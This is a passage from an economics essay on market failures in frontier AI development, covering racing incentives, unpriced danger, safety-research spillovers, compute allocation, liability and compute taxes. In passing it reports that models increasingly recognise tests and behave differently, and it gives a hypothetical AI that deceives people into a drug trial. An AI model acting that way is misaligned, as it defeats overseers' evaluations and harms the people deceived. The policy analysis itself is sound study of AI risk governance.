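Access to finance also seems to justify its own policy instrument. Campiglio, Spiganti and Wiskich (2024) add banks to a model of directed technical change and assume that clean firms pay more to borrow than dirty ones. The best policy in the model combines a rising carbon tax, a generous but short-lived research subsidy, and a subsidy that reduces the cost of clean finance. Lenders also gain experience as they finance more clean projects, and the best carbon price for 2025 is 39 percent higher than it would be without financing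 costs.

Donald finds that learning by doing makes it harder for clean technology to overcome its late start, because the technology with the larger market gets more practice. Learning by doing strengthens clean technology only after it has begun to win the market. A subsidy for clean production would target the learning directly, but it would need funding, and governments raise money mostly through taxes that discourage work.

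In *Meeting Climate Targets under Distortionary Fiscal Policy*, Dobkowitz (2026) works out the best policy in a model where the government must meet a fixed limit on emissions. The government can tax carbon and wages and subsidise research, but it has no separate instrument for learning from production experience. The carbon tax also promotes this learning, since it moves production, and with it experience, towards clean energy. Throughout the transition, the tax stays more than 2 percent above the social cost of carbon, defined here as the value of being allowed to emit one more ton under the limit.

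The higher tax makes scientists leave fossil technology faster than they should, even though some of what they would have learned there, such as how to build better turbine rotors, is useful for clean energy. The government could keep some of them there by paying more for fossil research, but it would have to tax wages more heavily. In Dobkowitz's results, the government accepts most of the misallocation instead. Learning by doing raises the welfare loss from relying on such taxes by about 15 percent.

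## Which market failures frontier AI development involves

The emissions model needed two instruments because firms chose both how far to cut emissions and how much research to do. A frontier AI developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that builds the most capable general-purpose models, makes at least four choices: how fast to advance capabilities, how much to spend on safety research, whether to share the results, and when to release a finished model.

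Researchers give many reasons why these decisions might go wrong. The most common are that the danger falls on other people, that developers gain by overtaking rivals, that safety results help companies that did not pay for them, that a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and that outsiders cannot check how safe a model is. Some of these may be the same failure under different names, so the list does not yet show how many separate failures there are.

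### Danger that falls on other people

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, list market failures as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk. Companies have weak incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses a model to make fake sexual images of a real person, the harm to the victim is not an expense for the developer.

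Developers acknowledge much larger dangers. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This focus is hardly peculiar to Anthropic, because US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors. But the public's losses matter to investors only to the extent that they become losses for the company.

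Some of the danger from a company's frontier AI development falls on other developers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that Anthropic also warned about safety incidents involving other companies' models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an industry in which a catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all of them, so a company that speeds up bears only its own share of the danger it adds. Gan counts only the companies' losses, and including the public's would make the harm that the company doesn't bear far larger.

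Limited wealth is another reason a company does not bear all the risk it creates. If it owns 50 billion dollars and does 500 billion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth, however good the courts are. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers an accident costing 20 billion dollars, which the large technology companies could pay for and some start-ups could not. It concludes that limited wealth is not the industry's main distortion, and suggests that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would hardly act differently if they had to keep 20 billion dollars in cash.

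That seems right for an accident of this size, but no company could pay for the catastrophes that Anthropic describes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), they could be too large for insurers as well. Limited wealth leaves the same danger unpaid for as untraceable harm does, so the two count as one unpriced effect.

### The gain from overtaking rivals

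In Gan's model, the companies also compete for a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning it, so each company speeds up. But if they all finish a month earlier, their odds and the prize stay the same. The contest effect is this gain to one developer from speeding up, which adds nothing for the industry as a whole.

Investors seem to expect the companies leading the AI race to earn enormous profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives valuations from 2025 of about 75 times annual revenue for OpenAI and 800 times for xAI, which investors would hardly pay otherwise. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that it may be impossible to reconcile the race with safety.

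Competition also affects release dates. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position. Executives have an interest in blaming rivals for their own haste, but this warning is better evidence than an interview because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

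Competition can encourage safety. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so developers have good reason to work on that problem, but they gain much less from preventing a rare catastrophe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that buy access to an AI model and pay for its accidents, such as travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

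### Safety results that help rivals

A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users costs the same to develop whether one company uses it or ten. Safety research therefore has knowledge spillovers, like research on solar cells. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that much of the cost comes at the start, before anyone knows whether the method will work, which makes companies even less willing to pay for it. It cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey suggests that companies do too little safety research, but it doesn't show that spillovers are the reason, since companies would also do too little if they didn't have to pay for the harm their models might cause others.

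Tsoy's model helps to separate the two explanations. An AI supplier can improve its model's safety for all its customers at once, but it negotiates a fee with each of them separately. Suppose an improvement costs 10 million dollars and saves each of ten travel agencies 2 million, and the supplier can raise each agency's fee by 0.8 million. The supplier would collect only 8 million in extra fees, so it does not make the improvement, even though the agencies would save 20 million in total. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but they cannot arrange this through separate negotiations. Tsoy concludes only that the supplier may invest too little, and Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

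In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examine how much of AI safety is a public good. Knowledge from safety research largely is, because any number of developers can use it and it usually spreads even if a company keeps it secret for a while, but the computing power, money and skilled researchers that produce it are not. A breakthrough in safety is a "best shot" good, since one success can supply everyone. Other parts of safety depend on the "weakest link", because one careless developer can endanger the rest. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could obscure the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the danger.

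Their distinction separates research from everyday precautions. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its use of computing power (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Running a monitor, like running a scrubber, makes one company's own operations safer, while a better design for either is something other companies can copy. A developer that paid for all the danger from its models would have good reason to run enough monitors, but not to do enough research on them.

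### What outsiders cannot check

Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that developers disclose little of this. They also report that the tests themselves are poor evidence, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A customer who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will not pay more for care, just as the tenant would not pay more for a good boiler.

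In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its computing power and to admit outside evaluators. It estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). So far, Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

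With perfect information, customers would pay for protection against harm to themselves, but not for the safety of strangers. For catastrophic danger, secrecy is therefore mainly an obstacle to correcting other market failures rather than a separate failure, because a government has to measure a danger before it can charge for it.

### Removing one failure at a time

Three unpriced effects remain: the danger to others, the contest effect and the spillovers from safety research. In an invented example that isolates each effect, three companies are developing similar models. A company that finishes a month sooner earns 100 million dollars from new customers, which is also what society gains, and takes another 300 million from its rivals. The faster schedule also adds expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost, and the company pays for only a tenth of that harm.

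The company can also spend 80 million dollars on a safety project that reduces the danger from its own model, and does the same for each rival's model if the rivals learn the results. In the table, correcting the danger means that every company bears all the expected harm from its own model, and correcting spillovers means that rivals pay what the results are worth to them.

| Failures corrected | The company speeds up if the month adds less danger than | It funds the project if its own danger falls by at least |
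|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 million | 800 million |
| Contest effect | 1,000 million | 800 million |
| Spillovers | 4,000 million | 267 million |
| Danger | 400 million | 80 million |
| Danger and contest effect | 100 million | 80 million |
| Danger and spillovers | 400 million | 27 million |
| All three | 100 million | 27 million |

The figures in the last row are the best ones for society.

The case for a single failure rests on the row for danger. A developer that bore the full expected harm would slow down and pay for safety research, and in the example both decisions improve tenfold. In practice the improvement might be larger, because companies that paid for their own danger would want each other's safety results, and a handful of developers could agree to share the cost more easily than thousands of polluters could. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*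 (2025) recommends such joint research as a way out of a race to the bottom. The prize for winning the race would also shrink, since the winner would have to pay for the danger of the product it sells. And if moving a month faster added 2 billion dollars of expected harm, no company that had to pay for that harm would do it for a gain of 400 million. On this view, the race and the neglect of safety research both happen because developers don't pay for the danger they create.

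But a developer could still gain by overtaking its rivals. In the example, it goes ahead whenever the extra danger is between 100 and 400 million dollars, although society loses. This problem remains even if the danger at full speed is very large. The developer would slow down a great deal, but it would stop slowing once another month of delay prevented less than 400 million dollars of harm, while society would want it to keep slowing.

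The developer still could not charge rivals for copying its results. In Tsoy's model, the supplier may invest too little even though the businesses that use AI bear the whole cost of its accidents. Tsoy finds much the same when the supplier is liable as well. Plentiful safety research would not necessarily end the race either. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a pace they do not control. They can still end up racing even when that pace is close to the fastest possible pace of development.

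Making a developer bear the full expected harm also requires somebody to estimate that harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. If that company will pay only after a disaster, it acts on its own estimate.

The case for several failures is stronger because it requires only that the contest and the spillovers still affect some decisions, which they do. But the case for one failure is right that most of the gain could come from making companies pay for the danger they create. In the example, if a policy paid for safety results but didn't make the company pay for its danger, the company would still reject a project that would cut that danger by 250 million dollars.

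#### From failures to instruments

Three failures may need fewer than three instruments. Danger and the contest both distort speed, so one charge on speed could correct both, as one limit on the ferry's fare corrected monopoly and pollution. Adding a payment for published safety research would achieve the best outcome in the example. But a charge on speed gives a company no reason to monitor its models. Once developers can also choose their precautions, the government needs another instrument to reward those precautions, such as a charge on the danger itself. Speed, precautions and research then require three instruments in total.

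A single high charge on danger can correct how fast companies go but still lead them to duplicate safety research. At four times the expected harm, the charge would make the company in the example stop speeding up at the right point. But suppose a safety project costs 80 million dollars and would cut the danger from each of the three companies by 30 million. If one company does the project and shares the results, the total benefit is 90 million, which is more than the cost. Each company has reason to keep its results secret, though, because a rival could use them to go faster. With the high charge, all three would do the same project privately, spending 240 million in total for the same 90 million of benefit.

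### Whether safety and speed can move separately

All this assumes that a developer can change its safety work without changing its speed by a fixed amount. Both use the same computing power, or compute, which might seem to tie them together. But compute has a third use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides it between capability research, x, safety research, s, and serving customers, i:

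x + s + i = 1

A developer divides its compute among capability research, safety and customers. The three shares must add up to 100 percent, so it can choose two of them freely. Gan starts from 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. If a developer moves 5 points from customers to safety, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes the 5 points from capability research, they arrive later. Only a developer with no customers and no way to buy more chips would have to take every extra point for safety from capability research. Real developers can move compute between uses, and Anthropic's filing describes its own as "a single, fungible pool".

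By the same arithmetic, a limit on capability research does not by itself direct compute to safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two illustrative allocations of a company's compute. Without a slowdown, capability research takes 66 percent. With a slowdown, it takes 20 percent and customers get 51 percent, which leaves at most 29 percent for safety and everything else.

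Speed and safety affect each other. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also lengthens the exposure at each level. In Gan's model of the race, extra safety work makes haste less dangerous, so companies speed up, which offsets part of the safety benefit. Like the effect of road spending on homes, these cross-effects change how each instrument should be set, but not how many are needed.

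Some safety work also advances capabilities, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They think a company can separate some safety work fairly cleanly, including tests, incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful output. But making models more reliable, or finding ways to supervise systems too complex for people to check, can also make the models more useful. Suppose a unit of capability research adds 1 to capability and nothing to safety, while a unit of safety research adds 1 to safety and 0.3 to capability. The two kinds of research are still independent, and a developer can offset the side effect by doing 0.3 units less capability research for each unit of safety research. They would stop being independent only if all safety work advanced capability and safety in the same proportions as capability research does.

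A government also has to distinguish safety research from capability research. If it pays for safety research, companies will be tempted to relabel capability research as safety research, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job and classify it by purpose, but they argue that this basic method would fail if companies tried to evade it, and that it needs stronger auditing. Even an honest auditor will still find it hard to classify research that serves both purposes. The remedy is probably to start by supporting safety research that can be separated from capability research, where the two instruments overlap least.

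### How far the parallel with carbon goes

In frontier AI development, danger corresponds to emissions and safety research to clean research. Pricing the harm would raise demand for safety research, as it did for clean research in the emissions model. Developers that do not pay for danger have little use for each other's safety results, which is why correcting spillovers alone has so little effect in the table.

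The contest effect fits less well. Jaffe and colleagues judged that spillovers from research outweigh, on average, the business that firms take from rivals. Frontier capability research may be an exception, because the expected prize is so large and the research adds danger. A government that subsidised all research equally to correct for spillovers could make the race worse.

An official can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel burned, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the danger from an AI model. A better method of supervising AI may also help a company build a more dangerous system sooner, whereas a better solar cell does not usually make coal power cheaper.

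## What economic models find when the failures are separated

Gan's model of the race starts from a published scenario rather than invented figures like those in the last example. It calculates how the probability of catastrophe changes when one failure disappears and another remains. The scenario, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, covers the takeoff period, the time between an AI that can do a machine learning engineer's job and one that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, three leading developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. Both numbers are the group's judgments.

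Each developer in the model chooses only how much of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

### A developer's reasons to hurry

A developer's payoff is

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (pΠ + B)

H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the takeoff period, and e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding one. In the scenario, H is 1.39, so that chance is 25 percent. T is the number of months until the developer finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, because later money is worth less. The bracket is the developer's expected value at the end. The developer has a value B however the race turns out, and it wins a prize Π with probability p. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times B, so a developer with a one-in-three chance of winning expects 2B.

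Finishing ahead of rivals raises p, the developer's chance of winning the prize. It is 35 percent instead of 33.3 when the developer is a month ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other. With a prize of 3B, the extra 1.67 percentage points are worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of the 2B the developer expected. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, so finishing a month earlier gains the developer 2.75 percent in total.

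Haste also adds danger. When developers move at full speed, a month of delay gives safety researchers time to remove about four times as much danger as the longer exposure adds. On balance, each extra month lowers H by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month and calls the value of a month, V. V falls as developers slow down, because less danger remains to remove.

If one of the three finishes a month sooner, it adds V/3 to the hazard, because its models account for a third of the industry's danger. It counts only the threat to itself, so it keeps speeding up as long as V/3 is below 2.75 percent. The value of a month at which it stops, which Gan calls the hurdle, is

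hurdle = 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percent a month

Gan rounds this to 8.3 and splits it into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the shared-hazard effect and 7.5 for the contest effect.

If the three developers jointly set one speed, the contest would give them no reason to hurry, and each would face all of the added danger. They would slow down until V reached 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower.

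### Removing one effect, then the other

Gan removes the contest by giving every developer the same chance of winning the prize, regardless of its speed. Gan removes the shared-hazard effect by making each developer account for all the danger its own research adds.

| Effects still at work | Hurdle (percent a month) | Compute for capability research (percent) | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
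|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Neither (a common limit on speed) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

A common limit lowers the probability by 69 points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If the shared-hazard effect is removed first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. Neither figure is the contest's true share, and averaging them to get 65 percent is only a convention.

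The two effects multiply each other, so the order in which they are removed changes how much of the reduction in danger is attributed to each. Removing the contest divides the hurdle by 11, from 8.25 to 0.75 if it goes first or from 2.75 to 0.25 if it goes second. Removing the shared-hazard effect divides the hurdle by 3 in either order. But the first cut in the hurdle prevents much more danger than the second, so most of the reduction is attributed to whichever effect is removed first. Splitting the hurdle into 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 is misleading for the same reason. The contest adds only 2.5 percent to a developer's gain from a month's haste, and this becomes 7.5 because the developer ignores two thirds of the danger.

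Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then sets the contest effect to the strength needed to explain that share rather than measuring it. If developers race partly because their leaders underestimate the danger, the model's contest effect wrongly includes the effect of their optimism.

The results change in a less dangerous scenario, where the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. The value of a month at that speed is then only 1.7 percent, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain the race. Removing the contest divides the hurdle by about 2.3, compared with 3 for removing the shared-hazard effect. The common limit lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. Removing only the contest lowers it to about 10 percent, and removing only the shared-hazard effect lowers it to about 8 percent. The contest accounts for 69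 percent of the reduction if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest fits, because discounting and shared hazard alone would push developers past half their compute. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, though these do not assume a fast takeoff, which should make catastrophe more likely. Across Gan's other checks, removing the contest first closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. The finding that both effects matter is therefore more robust than any ranking of them.

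#### Where the public's losses would come in

Making companies pay for danger did more than ending the contest in the earlier example, but the reverse seems true in the first version of Gan's scenario. The two differ in whose losses count. Gan's developers share the danger only with one another, so making each one count all of it only triples the loss it considers. Suppose the public would lose ten times as much as the three companies together. A developer that had to pay for all these losses would count 11 times the industry's loss, and its hurdle would fall from 2.75 to 0.25. That matches the pace of the common limit, even with the contest still running. This rough calculation leaves out what the public would gain from faster progress, as does Gan's payoff.

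Because Gan's developers choose nothing but their speed, one limit on it is enough to correct both effects.

#### Publishing everything

Gan finds that full open publication would have the same result without a limit. If every developer published all its capability findings at once, they would all work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would end. Shared hazard would also stop distorting speed. A developer working alone gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but counts only a third of the danger. With shared findings, it would get a third of the benefit of its extra research and count a third of the danger, so it would weigh the two as the industry would.

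Actual releases are far from this. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start during the delay, and one that keeps some research private again has a reason to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too, and people who would use published findings to do harm, so the result is more useful for understanding the two effects than as advice.

### When customers pay for safety research

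Gan's paper on compute allocation starts from the same scenario but supports a different policy instrument. In its main case, the best policy barely changes capability research and moves compute from customers to safety research.

Here a regulator chooses all three shares of a single developer's compute. It minimizes the probability of catastrophe under two constraints. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, about two months' worth, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

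Raising safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute, with all of the increase taken from customers, lowers the probability from 75 to 58 percent. Spending the same budget early lowers it to 51 percent. The best schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the midpoint of the capability scale. Early safety research protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less at the start because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. In the scenario with 25 percent danger, this schedule lowers the probability to 14 percent.

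The best tested mix, which may also cut capability research, reaches 50 percent, an improvement of less than a point. Cutting research adds almost nothing if customers can use the chips that capability research frees when the takeoff period ends.

Moving a percentage point of compute to safety lowers the hazard 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up. But customers lose about 68 percent more, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when the research finishes. If customers can use those chips, they lose less for the same reduction in hazard when the compute comes from their own share. If they can't, the later finish hurts them little, and they lose less when the compute comes from capability research.

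#### Why the two papers favour different levers

The race model leaves out customers' losses. Slowing down costs the developers in it 0.25 percent a month, so the common limit stretches the takeoff period to 69 months. The allocation paper caps those losses, and its results depend mostly on that cap. None of the rules Gan reports for its main cases uses more than five and a half months of the permitted delay.

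Time explains most of the gap between 6 percent and 51 percent. When Gan allows the common limit in the race model to delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best limit puts 7.7 percent of compute into capability research, and the probability is 47 percent. Nobody has proposed how to hold three companies, let alone their foreign rivals, to 0.06 percent of compute for capability research for almost six years, so the 47 percent is more useful for comparing the two levers, although it too does not account for what customers lose.

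The gap between the levers also narrows if customers can give up more. With a budget of 69 percent of their takeoff-period services, safety research funded only by customers lowers the probability to 30 percent. Adding cuts in capability research lowers it to 21 percent if customers can use the freed chips and 14.5 percent if they can't. Each further point taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so beyond some level slowing the research does less harm.

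The starting share of compute that goes to research also matters. If it is above 64 percent, cutting research delays the finish so little that the compute for extra safety research should come from there, however much customers could use. Anthropic's share filing implies that at least 73 percent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those figures, extra safety research should come out of capability work. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

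#### Safety requirements without a limit on speed

The 51 percent depends on the regulator also holding capability research to half of compute or less. Competing developers would not keep to that limit on their own. In Gan's race model, when every developer has to double safety research to 10 percent of compute, capability research rises from 50 to 59 percent, and the probability falls only from 75 to 67.5 percent. When safety research takes 25 percent, developers put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the probability is 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4 percent.

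Making safety research more productive has a similar result. If each month of research yields a quarter more knowledge, the probability falls to 63 percent if developers keep the same speed, but only to 66 percent once they adjust it. In Gan's cases, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of such gains. The White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no limit on speed, would leave the hurdle unchanged.

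To get the full benefit of a safety requirement, a government would also have to limit speed.

Neither paper can test whether developers do too little safety research because rivals would benefit from it. The allocation paper has only one developer. The race model holds each developer's safety share fixed because, as Gan explains, serving customers adds nothing to a developer's payoff, so a developer that could choose would move all of its customers' compute to safety research. In that model, each developer also learns only from its own work. The case for paying separately for shared safety results has to rest on other evidence, such as Tsoy's model of AI suppliers.

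### Whether developers could slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, developers choose one speed at the start and keep it, so none can punish a rival for breaking a promise. A voluntary pledge to go slowly fails because any developer would gain by exceeding the agreed speed. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute anyway, its rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of the one achieved when the same limit binds every developer.

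*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms change speed whenever they like and watch each other do it. A firm's profit grows at a rate a as its own models improve, and shrinks at a rate b as its rival's do. Safety improves at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen. Call the danger of racing, averaged into a single constant rate, h. Three outcomes are possible:

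- if h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race, and permanent pacing from a level start cannot be an equilibrium;
- if h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may either race or develop no faster than safety improves;
- if h is above (1 − g)a, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The contest creates the band between them, which has width (1 − g)b. Within this band, both firms would earn more if both paced themselves, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. In one example with h = 0.9, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it waits for a racing rival to catch up, and 0.3448 if it races at once.

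The firms can avoid racing if each paces itself for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other stops. Faster safety progress makes this easier because holding back then sacrifices less growth. It also helps if each firm can see what models the other has. A firm that keeps its newest models internal can build a lead before its rival notices, so in the middle band pacing may last only if the delay before release is short. Disclosure of internal models is therefore useful even without a charge or a limit.

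This result is more hopeful than Gan's, mostly because the model assumes that firms can observe and retaliate. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they would still race if a danger were small for them and enormous for everyone else. And because g is fixed, the model cannot represent underspending on safety.

#### The number of competitors

More developers make a race more dangerous in Gan's model. With two, three and four developers, the hurdle is 5.0, 8.3 and 10.6 percent a month, and the probability of catastrophe is 53, 75 and 81 percent. These figures assume that adding developers doesn't change the industry's danger at a given speed. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, developers may slow down a little as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

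Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to have negative value for it. Staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win.

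The effect of extra resources also depends on that critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of competitors, they also make it safer, because firms can spend the extra on safety as well as speed. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Dziuda as favouring, in some cases, policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. These are two instruments, and the second could backfire without the first. The three economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it may lead private firms to be more careful.

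They are more optimistic than Gan about a single firm's restraint, expecting that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the firms start level and one shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value and speed up when it is small. Gan's chosen numbers fall exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't respond at all. Because the size of the prize is uncertain, a firm can't count on its rivals slowing down.

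### Liability and the date of release

Developers also decide when to release a finished model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this decision, first for one firm and then for two. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers an extra benefit of C. An unsafe product does harm D, and the firm pays L of that in liability. The firm can release now and learn from the result, or test first and release later.

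It might seem that the firm should pay for all the harm. Suppose D is 30 and C is 2. Released once, without testing, the product benefits society if the chance that it is unsafe is below 9.1 percent. A firm liable for all 30 would release it only below 3.2 percent, because it bears the whole harm and earns only a third of the benefit. Choi and colleagues show that the right liability is

L = D / (1 + C)

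which is 10 in this case. The firm then releases the product exactly when society would want it to, now or after testing. One instrument corrects two unpriced effects, the harm to others and the benefit to consumers, since a single firm's release affects both.

This result no longer holds when the firm has a competitor. Suppose two firms each have a product with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and tests would show for certain by next year whether it is. A firm that releases now loses 0.1 on average (a gain of 0.9 against an expected liability of 1), so both should wait. But a firm that releases first keeps 70 percent of next year's market instead of half. If the risks are independent, there is an 81 percent chance that both products are safe, in which case going first is worth an extra 0.2. The expected gain of 0.162 exceeds the loss of 0.1, so each firm does better by releasing now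 if the other waits. Both therefore release now, each loses 0.1 on average, and neither gains a lead.

If the two products use the same underlying methods, they are more likely to both be safe. In the extreme case, the chance that both are safe is 90 percent, and the gain from going first rises to 0.18. So Choi and colleagues propose setting liability to align the firms' joint interests with society's, and then reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity between systems. They doubt that governments have good tools for the second step, so they consider regulating releases directly.

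In the example, a liability above about 12.2 stops the rush without that step. Between 10.6 and 12.2, both rushing and waiting are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. The higher liability does no damage if tests are perfect, but if they are imperfect it can also stop a firm from releasing a product that has passed its test and that society would want.

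Competition can also make firms too slow. When the products are similar and tests are poor, the best way to learn whether one product is safe is to watch the other in use, so each firm prefers to let its rival release first. This knowledge spillover delays release, counteracting the contest's pressure to release early. A single fixed penalty on early release would reduce one of these distortions and worsen the other.

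### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Governments may find it easier to tax or restrict computing chips than to regulate research or releases. An earlier paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), models whether doing so would reduce danger. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers its chance of causing a disaster. Because a disaster harms all developers, the model includes both a contest and a shared hazard, but it does not separate their effects.

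In simplified form, the two relationships are

performance = (performance compute)^β

safety = (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

The exponents α and β measure how fast more compute improves safety and performance, respectively. A third exponent, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. When developers are alike, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

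Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the condition is θ > 1, and a tax halves both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent, because the weaker systems are so much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, because the loss of safety work outweighs that benefit. Jensen and colleagues vary θ rather than estimate it, so it is unknown whether any real tax would raise or lower the odds.

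A tax on compute gives a developer no reason to prefer one activity to the other, because both use compute, just as clean and dirty production both use electricity. Gan's race model has a related weakness. If safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even developers acting together would not slow down.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising compute for one developer. A large enough subsidy can reduce the chance of a disaster to any level the government chooses, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it lets the developer compete harder while its rivals can still win. A government that began a large subsidy programme and cut it back halfway could therefore increase the danger.

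## Proposals built on one lever and proposals built on several

Taxing compute is one of the levers that people have suggested for governing AI. Some of the others change several decisions at once, while some packages with many measures change only one. It helps to ask which choices each proposal would change, which unpriced effects it would leave alone, and how many of its settings a government could adjust independently.

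### Making developers pay for harm

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants to rely mainly on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. A tax works better than lawsuits for carbon dioxide, because economists can estimate the damage from a ton but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks lawsuits work better for AI, because nobody can say how much danger a given training run adds, but courts can often trace harm from an AI system to its developer.

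Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does no matter how careful the developer was. Under the more lenient standard of negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it has no reason to look for precautions beyond the established ones.

Neither standard works for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. Weil would therefore make developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each person harmed.

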